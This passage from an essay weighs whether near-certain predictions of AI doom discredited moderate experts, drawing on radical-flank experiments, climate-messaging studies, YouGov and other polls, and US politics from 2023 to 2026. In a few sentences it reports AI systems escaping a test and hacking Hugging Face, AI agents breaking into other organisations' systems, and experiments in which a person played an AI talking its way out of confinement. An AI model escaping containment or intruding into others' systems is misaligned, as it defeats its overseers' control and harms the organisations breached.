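| Climate: willingness to act (100-point scale) | 53.1 | 48.9 | 0.13 |

These gains are real but small. If you picked one person at random from each condition of the climate experiment, the one who had read about stone-throwing would support the moderate group more strongly only about 54 per cent of the time. Participants also rated the moderate group as less radical after reading about the violent one, as a contrast effect would predict.

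The result for aims is more relevant to AI doom. In the climate experiment, the other group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Average support for the moderate group was about 71.5 when the other group made the extreme demand and 71.0 when it made the milder one. Allowing for sampling error, the effect of the extreme demand on support was probably between a loss of about two points and a gain of about three.

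In the animal-rights experiment, participants didn't hold the extreme group's aims against the moderates, even though they didn't like those aims. The group that wanted to end all eating of animals scored 2.53 for support, against 4.46 for the group that wanted better farms.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more because outsiders trust actions more than words. By that reasoning, a stated p(doom) should neither help nor harm moderates much, since it is only words. The protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates resemble the radicals in these experiments more than Yudkowsky does.

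A serious reason for caution, though, is that participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes contrast more likely, and nobody told them that the groups were really the same. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents convince the public that two factions are one, the benefit could shrink or turn into harm. Critics of AI safety have tried to do this, as when Andreessen put Hinton in the same group as Yudkowsky.

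The climate experiment also gives weak evidence of assimilation. Participants thought other people would approve of the moderate group more when the radical group was violent. After the researchers controlled for this expectation, the remaining effect of the violence was to lower support for the moderates.

Later studies have mostly had similar results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave people fake newspaper articles about a campaign over sustainable catering at a British university (485 participants) and about an American anti-fracking movement (455). The presence of a radical group raised support for the moderates in the catering experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the fracking one. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after a real protest, Just Stop Oil's week-long campaign to block London's M25 motorway in November 2022, suggest that growing awareness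 of the group increased support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth.

Extreme protests can still hurt a cause while helping its moderates. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with movements such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Simpson's team looked for such wider damage, for instance to people's willingness to eat less meat, and found none.

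### Dire warnings about the climate

The belief that frightening messages backfire owes a lot to *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 article by Feinberg and Willer. They proposed that many people need to believe the world is just and orderly, and that when a warning of undeserved catastrophe threatens this belief, people protect it by doubting the warning.

In one experiment, 97 students at Berkeley filled in a questionnaire about whether people get what they deserve, then read a news article about global warming. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, every article began with the same facts, but half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions. The other experiment had only 45 participants. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that they unscrambled sentences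 meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or its opposite.

In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) summarise the original finding on dire messages. Among people with a strong belief in a just world, these messages increased scepticism about climate change if the problem seemed unsolvable and reduced it if the problem seemed solvable. People often cite this more broadly as "dire messages backfire". If the summary is right, Yudkowsky's 2022 post, which said that survival was unattainable, should have made such people more sceptical of AI risk. His 2025 book with Soares might not, since it offers a solution, which is to stop building superintelligence.

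The 2011 result may well be wrong. In 2021, a group of researchers including Willer and Feinberg called the 2011 studies underpowered and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people. A comparison between two halves of a group of 45 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, six times the size of the radical flank effect on support. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

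Larger tests have found modest effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) first reports five replication studies with 3,216 people, which found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade people. The researchers then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the parties. None increased donations. If carefully designed messages change opinion this little, a single alarming quotation probably doesn't change it much either, although years of repetition might.

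*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested a deliberately gloomy message alongside others in 63 countries, with about 59,000 participants. According to the researchers' account in Resilience, the message told readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that it increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12 per cent, more than any other message tested.

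The same dire warning was among the least effective approaches in Norway, according to Norwegian SciTech News (2024). Writing a letter to future generations increased support for climate policy the most there. So a frightening message may spread further than others without persuading more people, which would help explain why a few near-certain statements about AI are so well known.

Experts can also make a claim more alarming without making it less persuasive. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* told some of its 10,527 participants that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and told others that scientists also agree it is a crisis. Both messages reduced misunderstandings of what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations, and raised belief and worry very slightly. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference. But the crisis message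 reported a consensus, whereas Yudkowsky's estimate is far above what most AI researchers give.

Results in this field can also fail to replicate. A 2018 study found that a threatening climate message increased people's perception of risk and their intention to become activists. Three years later, in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the study with the same materials and a similar sample. They could not reproduce either effect, according to FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

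These experiments all measured whether a message persuaded its readers. They did not test the accusation against advocates who are nearly certain of AI doom, which is that they make people trust other, calmer speakers less.

### Failed forecasts and overconfidence

Confident forecasts may damage a whole field when they fail. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates for 48 of them had passed, and all 48 were wrong. Rode said that a string of such failures "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science" (quoted in Labroots, 2021).

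That is plausible, but Rode and Fischbeck reviewed forecasts and did not measure anybody's trust. Their data better support the claim that the public mostly encounters confident forecasts, including many by non-scientists. Forecasts that mention uncertainty have a smaller presence online, and scientists mention uncertainty far more often than non-scientists do. The difference in online presence could have other causes, such as scientists being worse at publicity.

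Fischbeck complained partly that so many forecasters admitted no uncertainty about the date. Yudkowsky has mostly avoided dates, so his prediction of extinction cannot expire as those 48 forecasts did. People who say that AI will probably end the world by 2030 put other people's credibility at greater risk, because they can be proved wrong when the date passes.

A little evidence suggests that sounding less sure helps the person speaking. A *Preregistration* for a large test of trust in American climate scientists describes an experiment by Hendriks, Janssen and Jucks (2023), in which participants attributed more expertise to scientists who presented two-sided arguments. This suggests that a moderate expert who admits the weaknesses of the case for worry would seem more expert than one who doesn't. It isn't evidence that an overconfident colleague makes that expert less believable.

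### Messages about AI

The largest experiments on AI tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, which was a common complaint in September 2026. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments in 2024. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, immediate harm or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none.

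The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The results for immediate harm were less consistent. In February, the headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm. In May, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harm to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in June. These results give little support to the distraction theory, and participants in every group were more worried about immediate harm than about extinction.

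*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals. It adds that talk of extinction could still affect what institutions fund and regulate, an effect that a survey of readers can't detect.

Hoes and Gilardi's result is also mild evidence against a simple backlash, because people who read about catastrophe became somewhat more inclined to believe in it. But their participants read headlines in the style of The New York Times, so the study did not test how people react when they see someone laughed at for saying on television that everyone will die.

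A poll by Grace and Young, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), comes closest to testing a stated probability. They asked about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, for their p(doom), showed each one an argument, and asked again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates.

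A reader suggested a simpler explanation for this apparent setback for moderate experts. The argument included the experts' risk estimate of around 5 per cent, while participants' own estimates had an average of 24 per cent and a median of 11. Participants with higher estimates may have lowered them because they believed the experts. If so, people move their estimates towards a probability they hear, and hearing 99 per cent might raise them.

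Grace and Young's data are too noisy to establish that extreme statements discredit moderate ones. Participants rated a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, as the third most compelling argument for human extinction. The way people entered their answers also affected how much their estimates changed. In an early round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. That round was very small, but it suggests that rebuttals matter at least as much as the original claim, which is a problem for any study that omits them.

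*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and chose which was most and which was least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of six themes.

The ranking is useful for campaigners, but one theme has to come last in any ranking, so last place doesn't mean that the message put anybody off. The researchers think a slogan as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may trigger a psychological defence against thinking about death, but they did not test this. They also did not compare a 99 per cent risk with a 10 per cent one.

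The polling firm Engagious varied both the message and the messenger in the focus groups reported in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

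In August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's AI had escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The response was much stronger, and warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the stronger response.

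Musk and Amodei have given moderate estimates, and conservatives were unmoved by them. This could be assimilation, if those listeners had already learned to hear any such warning as doomerism, but it could equally be distrust of technology executives. Participants also supported six specific safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the public may still support such policies even if moderate experts lose credibility.

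### A near-certain speaker at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Soares was assessing the effect of his own talk, although his co-author, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, had put counterarguments to him on stage for about 35 minutes.

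The rise in the median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median moved up one range, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 kept their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| How much people had already heard about AI risk | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
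|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, and the only two self-described experts who moved went down. The new arguments may have persuaded the newcomers, or they may have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker. Without a control group, these explanations can't be separated. An earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, described in *Paper Summary*, also had no control group. It found that participants were more aware of extinction risk after seeing news items such as a video of Musk's warnings.

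The Harvard audience was also unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began, 50 per cent, was ten times the ESPAI median for the question that Kestin and Soares adapted. They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their estimates were conditional. About 180 people attended, and the 40 who answered only the first survey may well include anyone whom Soares annoyed.

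The study shows that an advocate like Soares, who is nearly certain of doom, can speak for an hour to willing listeners without driving most of them away. It can't show how he affects people who would never attend, or whether hearing him raised or lowered his listeners' trust in somebody like Hinton. After the talk, some of them might even find an estimate of 10 per cent complacent.

### Why a stated probability is a special case

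Two people who give 10 and 99 per cent for the same event disagree about a fact, whereas two protest groups can both be right to protest. A listener can treat both estimates as evidence, and might also take the gap between them as a sign that nobody knows and trust both speakers less. That would be a sensible kind of assimilation, but the protest experiments have no equivalent of it.

Suppose her own estimate is 1 per cent, and she averages it with a moderate expert's 10 per cent and an advocate's 99 per cent. If she gives the expert a weight of w and the advocate a weight of v, and keeps the rest for her own view, her new estimate in per cent is:

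(1 − w − v) × 1 + w × 10 + v × 99 = 1 + 9w + 98v

If she gives the expert half the weight and has never heard the advocate, her estimate is 5.5 per cent. If she then hears the advocate and gives him a weight of only 2 per cent, her estimate rises to about 7.5 per cent. The weight she gives the expert would have to fall from 50 to about 28 per cent to bring her estimate back to 5.5 per cent.

A survey that measured only her worry could therefore find no change, even though the advocate had cut the expert's influence on her by almost half. Worry can also fall without a loss of trust. In Grace and Young's poll, people may have become less worried because they trusted the experts.

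People may not hear much difference between a 10 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of doom. Axios compared a 10 per cent estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and said that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear such warnings as a safety alarm. That is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement, but if it is right, people take both estimates to mean "don't get on the plane", which leaves little room for contrast between them.

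### The missing experiment

A direct test would give everybody the same article by a moderate expert, who puts the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control at 10 per cent this century. Beforehand, researchers would assign people at random to read one of five things:

| Group | What they read before the expert's article |
|---|---|
| A | An article about technology that doesn't mention AI risk |
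| B | An advocate who puts the risk at 99% |
| C | The same advocate, followed by a commentator who ridicules him |
| D | An advocate who puts the risk at 15% and is otherwise identical |
| E | The 15% advocate, followed by the same ridicule |

The researchers would then ask participants how competent and honest the expert seems, how likely they think the outcome is, and which policies they support. The expert should do better in group B than in group A if contrast is stronger, and worse if assimilation is stronger.

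Groups D and E are included because critics mocked moderate people too. If ridicule harms the expert as much when the advocate said 15 per cent as when he said 99, the harm comes from the ridicule and near-certainty adds nothing to it. If the harm is much greater at 99 per cent, near-certain advocates do help critics discredit everyone else.

*Narratives of hope and concern?*, an American experiment on the credibility of climate scientists, is a partial model for the missing experiment on whether extreme statements discredit moderate ones. It randomly assigned people to read a blog post by a pessimistic, optimistic or neutral scientist, and measured how credible that scientist seemed. The missing experiment would also have everyone read the same article by a second scientist.

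The experiment would need about 8,000 people across five groups, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size that Simpson's team found, takes about 800 people per group. Comparing the damage from ridicule at 99 per cent with the damage at 15 per cent takes about twice as many per group, because it combines the sampling errors of four groups.

Some participants should read the expert's statement a week later, because Simpson and colleagues expect assimilation to grow with time. In another version, the commentator could name the expert as one of the advocate's allies, as real critics do. Researchers should also define the event and the period exactly, so that all participants answer the same question.

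In even a good experiment run after September 2026, many participants would already have heard that AI might kill everyone, and some would have heard people laugh about it. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of one more statement that doom is nearly certain, which may differ from the effect of the first ones in 2023. It would also reveal little about ministers, editors and funders, who rarely fill in online surveys and whose opinion of a moderate expert can matter far more than an average voter's.

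## Have public concern and political attention fallen since the statements were made?

In spring 2026, Americans were about as worried that AI would end the human race as they had been in April 2023, just after TIME published Yudkowsky's essay, though their concern had fallen in between. Governments quickly took up the risk in 2023, the White House turned against the subject in 2025, and members of Congress returned to it in 2026.

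If statements that AI doom was nearly certain had discredited concern about AI, the public should have become less worried, fewer officials should have been willing to discuss the risk, or experts with moderate estimates should have lost access to people in power. Each of these happened for a while, so judging whether the statements were the cause depends heavily on when they happened and what else was going on.

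### One question, asked for three years

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys are snapshots. The best series on extinction comes from the polling firm YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, five days after Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and YouGov's November 2023 poll asked 1,989 people. MarketingProfs reported the result from the end of 2024, YouGov (2025) reported two more, and YouGov (2026) asked again between 31 March and 2 April 2026.

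| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Most of these polls had about 1,100 respondents, so two results must differ by about five percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The one-point difference between the first and last figures is too small to show a change, but the fall to 36 per cent and the recovery that followed were real.

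That fall is the best polling evidence that something had made extinction harder to take seriously, but people seem to have been calmer about AI in general at the time. Later, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, while concern about extinction also rose. If ridicule of doomers had caused the earlier fall, we would expect fear of extinction to have dropped while other worries held steady.

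People who follow AI closely were the most worried about extinction, although they have presumably seen the most ridicule of the idea. In late 2024, when concern was at its lowest, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 per cent of everyone. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, but if ridicule had discredited the risk, we would expect this group to be less concerned than the public.

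These figures don't measure p(doom), because a "concerned" person could think extinction likely, or unlikely but dreadful. The April 2023 question was also the last of three in a very short poll, while the questions in later polls came in long surveys about AI, and earlier questions in a survey can influence the answers to those that follow. The series began after the TIME essay, so it can't show whether the essay changed anybody's mind.

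YouGov had been asking Britons for six years what they saw as the top threats to human survival, and its *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden rise in the share who chose AI. By then the public had heard from Yudkowsky, but also from the senior figures who signed the Center for AI Safety's much more moderate statement about extinction. The near-certain statements didn't stop people from becoming worried that year, but it is unclear whether they contributed to the rise.

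### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

Concern in the United States has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, a difference the national totals don't show. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent.

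Conservatives' concern didn't fall during more than a year in which a Republican administration dismissed the danger, but it also didn't rise as AI improved enormously and liberals became more worried. Both groups could read the same essay and the same jokes about it, so the statements alone don't explain why only liberals' concern rose. The two groups listen to different politicians, which might explain the difference. Still, doomers may have put off conservatives who would otherwise have become worried too.

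Democrats also take the risks of AI in general more seriously than Republicans do. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats called these risks very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

### Why the autumn 2026 figures look so much higher

Several polls from late 2025 and 2026 found much larger majorities, but adding them to the end of the YouGov series would show a sharp rise that came mostly from differences in how the questions were worded.

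Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned in September that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone can agree with that without worrying that AI *will* cause the end of the human race, which is what YouGov asks about. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents may also have been thinking of human misuse of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting by themselves.

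The 2025 survey in which 53 per cent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity was also a YouGov poll, conducted in October among 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles adds that 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Yet in June 2025 and in spring 2026, no more than 45 per cent told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The difference is probably because people answer such questions loosely, and a change of wording can move the total by about ten points. It is less likely that many Americans expect AI to destroy humanity and aren't concerned about it.

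In Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, taken from 13 to 15 September 2026, 17 per cent called the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity almost certain, 20 per cent called it significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. The 63 per cent in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines all three groups, although someone who sees a moderate risk isn't necessarily afraid.

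Seventeen per cent of Americans chose the answer closest to Yudkowsky's view, whereas at most about 6 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey can have given a near-certain estimate. His statements didn't make near-certainty unthinkable to the public. About half of the people Politico polled also believed that the AI leaders issuing warnings were sincere.

### Worry about pace, jobs and extinction

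Many more people want AI to slow down than fear extinction. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls from that year.

| Poll | What it asked | Too fast, or should slow or stop | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | What should AI companies do about the speed of research? | 55% | 41% |
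| Quinnipiac, September | Should companies stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated? | 77% | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71% | 59% |

Quinnipiac's question probably produced the highest figure because it gave a good reason to slow down and implied that the delay would be temporary. The CBS poll's question did not mention a safety evaluation, and only 12 per cent wanted to stop development altogether, while 43 per cent wanted to slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, so many people with that fear want much less than Yudkowsky's ban.

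A person can think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the AP-NORC poll it reports, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

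Worry about jobs has nevertheless changed less than worry about extinction. The share of American workers concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI was 35 per cent in July 2023, 34 per cent in August 2024, 35 per cent in June 2025 and 36 per cent in spring 2026. The share may have dipped around December 2024, when MarketingProfs reported that 72 per cent of respondents were not concerned about this, though that figure may include people without jobs. Otherwise it stayed almost constant, so the recovery in fear of extinction can't simply reflect fear of unemployment.

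People find other harms more pressing than extinction. In spring 2026, 63 per cent of those YouGov asked were very concerned about deepfakes, 45 per cent about the replacement of human jobs and 18 per cent about the end of the human race. This ranking is not evidence that doomers put people off, because it was similar in 2023. In April of that year, soon after its first poll, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

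Fear of extinction also has little political weight. In June 2026, The Argument, an American magazine, found that about a quarter of voters thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6 per cent placed AI among their two most important issues. The largest protest specifically about AI safety, held in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. A politician could reasonably conclude that voters agree with the warnings but will not punish anyone for ignoring them.

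### What politicians did

In the months after reporters laughed at Peter Doocy's question, governments became much more willing to talk about AI catastrophe. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At least in the short run, this is close to the opposite of what one would expect if the statements had discredited concern about AI risk.

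The reversal came in 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June the Commerce Department dropped "Safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name, so the change of mood was not limited to one party or country.

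Experts with moderate views also lost ground in Washington. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a moderate estimate of the risk, and the company builds AI as fast as its competitors do. If officials treat even him as a scaremonger, moderates have lost some of their access, whoever is to blame.

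Congress never turned away from AI risk as sharply as the White House did. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. Senators had many reasons, including children's safety and states' rights, and few mentioned extinction.

The share of Americans concerned about extinction rose from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025, while the new administration was telling people to worry less. Officials were evidently not responding to a fall in public concern.

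In September 2026 the White House rejected slowing down AI development. When asked on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, Trump said he was not, and that he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". He later told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. His argument was about China and did not depend on Yudkowsky's high estimate of the probability of doom.

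By then, only 31 per cent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The Democrats had gained little from this, since 23 per cent trusted them more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

Other politicians had become more willing to discuss the danger. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. More proposals followed the September warnings. In December 2026, a month after the midterm elections, Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate the most advanced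 AI. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

None of these bills has become law, and with the president hostile, it seems unlikely that any will soon. But a federal power to limit the growth of AI is much closer to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2023 than anything in Biden's order. Politicians probably wouldn't have proposed it if they thought his side had been discredited.

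### Evidence that the statements did damage

Amodei is the most prominent person to say that extreme voices harmed the cause. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. He said they used off-putting language that recalled religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had made a backlash inevitable and polarised the issue, so that by 2025 politicians were mostly thinking about AI's opportunities.

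Amodei's dates fit the record fairly well. Public concern fell in 2024, Washington turned away from AI risk in 2025, and liberals and conservatives have moved apart. However, the gap grew because liberals became more worried, whereas a backlash should have made conservatives less worried. Amodei also had a motive to distance himself from the doomers, since Sacks had accused his company of fear-mongering three months earlier. He was in a good position to see how officials reacted, but he gave no evidence that they would have behaved differently if the extreme voices had kept quiet.

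It is also unclear how much of his complaint is about near-certainty. He used "doomerism" to mean both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. A person may or may not write in that quasi-religious style, whether their p(doom) is 20 per cent or 95 per cent.

There are also accounts of individuals being put off. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity", one participant described a brother who decided not to worry about AI specifically because of Yudkowsky. The brother saw him as a respected "alarmist" whose community seemed "culty", and concluded that its arguments weren't worth his time. The participant didn't blame him, reasoning that people don't normally study a doomsday cult's doctrines before rejecting it.

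The brother dismissed a whole subject because of one man, which is the effect that critics of the near-certain group describe. But his main examples were two older controversies that didn't involve a probability of doom. In one, Yudkowsky tried to suppress discussion of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. In the other, he refused to publish transcripts of experiments in which he played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. The same participant knew of an influential person who had lost interest after hearing that the community had links to the far right, which is also unrelated to doom.

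Two others in the discussion had the opposite reaction, saying the post had persuaded them to work on alignment themselves because they could no longer leave it to the experts. Another thought that far fewer people would have been convinced of the problem without Yudkowsky. One critic predicted that when something like AGI arrived and everybody was still alive, AI researchers would laugh at Yudkowsky for "still reciting his doomer nonsense". Sacks's reaction to GPT-5 three years later was similar.

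A forum like this is a poor place to count the people Yudkowsky has put off, because most of them would never visit it and come up only when a relative mentions them, while the people he recruited are there to post for themselves. Nobody knows the ratio between the two groups, and it may be very different among senators than among programmers.

### Other causes of the same changes

The turn in Washington has several explanations that do not involve Yudkowsky. The party that took power opposed regulation in most industries. It had the support of investors and companies that stood to lose a great deal from AI laws, and people linked to them later helped spread the attacks on safety advocates. On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which made any proposal to slow down seem likely to help China. For these reasons,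 the administration would probably have resisted regulation even if every advocate had been moderate.

But hostile officials found the word "doomer" useful, and it got its meaning partly from statements that AI doom was nearly certain. Commercial interests may explain why people wanted to attack AI safety, while the statements made the attack easier. That would be a real effect, though smaller than causing the backlash.

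The return of concern has other explanations too. In 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems, which put loss of control in the news. These incidents may have affected the September and October polls, but they came too late to explain the recovery to 45 per cent by spring, or the 59 per cent who told Fox News in January that AI was moving too quickly. In September, after the incidents, Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

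Warnings from people who build AI also became harder to dismiss. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a Google vice president responsible for AI safety.

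The statement calls for the means to carry out a slowdown, but not for an immediate one. It gives no probabilities and does not mention extinction. Some signatories go much further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must slow it down to survive.

Two months later, a few days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for slower development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him. Whatever the White House thought, people in the industry still took moderate worry seriously. A critic of Yudkowsky could say that insiders succeeded because they avoided his language. His supporters could argue that his years of calling for a shutdown made it possible for insiders to ask for a slowdown. It is also quite possible that the employees paid little attention to him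 and were reacting to the systems they worked with.

### Why the dates cannot settle it

The polls show what happened to public concern after Yudkowsky made his statements, but they don't show what effect the statements had, because we don't know what would have happened without them.

Concern was almost the same in 2026, when YouGov found it at 45 per cent, as in 2023, when it was 46 per cent, but this does not show what effect the statements had. For example, better AI could by itself have raised concern to 60 per cent, while the statements and the ridicule they attracted lowered it by 15 points. Or concern could have been heading down to 30 per cent as people got used to chatbots, and the statements added 15 points. The statements may also have had no effect at all.

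The effects of the events of spring 2023 on public opinion are particularly hard to separate. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the open letter calling for a six-month pause came out a week later, Yudkowsky's essay followed a week after that, and YouGov began its polling series within days. Public concern may also have drawn attention to the statements, since magazines and podcasts were more interested in predictions of the end of the world once ChatGPT had made their audiences nervous.

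The statements also continued. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, between two YouGov polls that put concern at 43 and then 45 per cent. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show whether the book raised concern or kept it from rising further.

Comparing similar people who had and had not heard the statements would be more informative, especially if pollsters had questioned both groups before and after the statements were made. If concern rose by ten points among those who had never heard of Yudkowsky and by only two among those who had, that would be some evidence of harm. YouGov's repeated question doesn't allow this comparison because it doesn't cover whose warnings people have heard.
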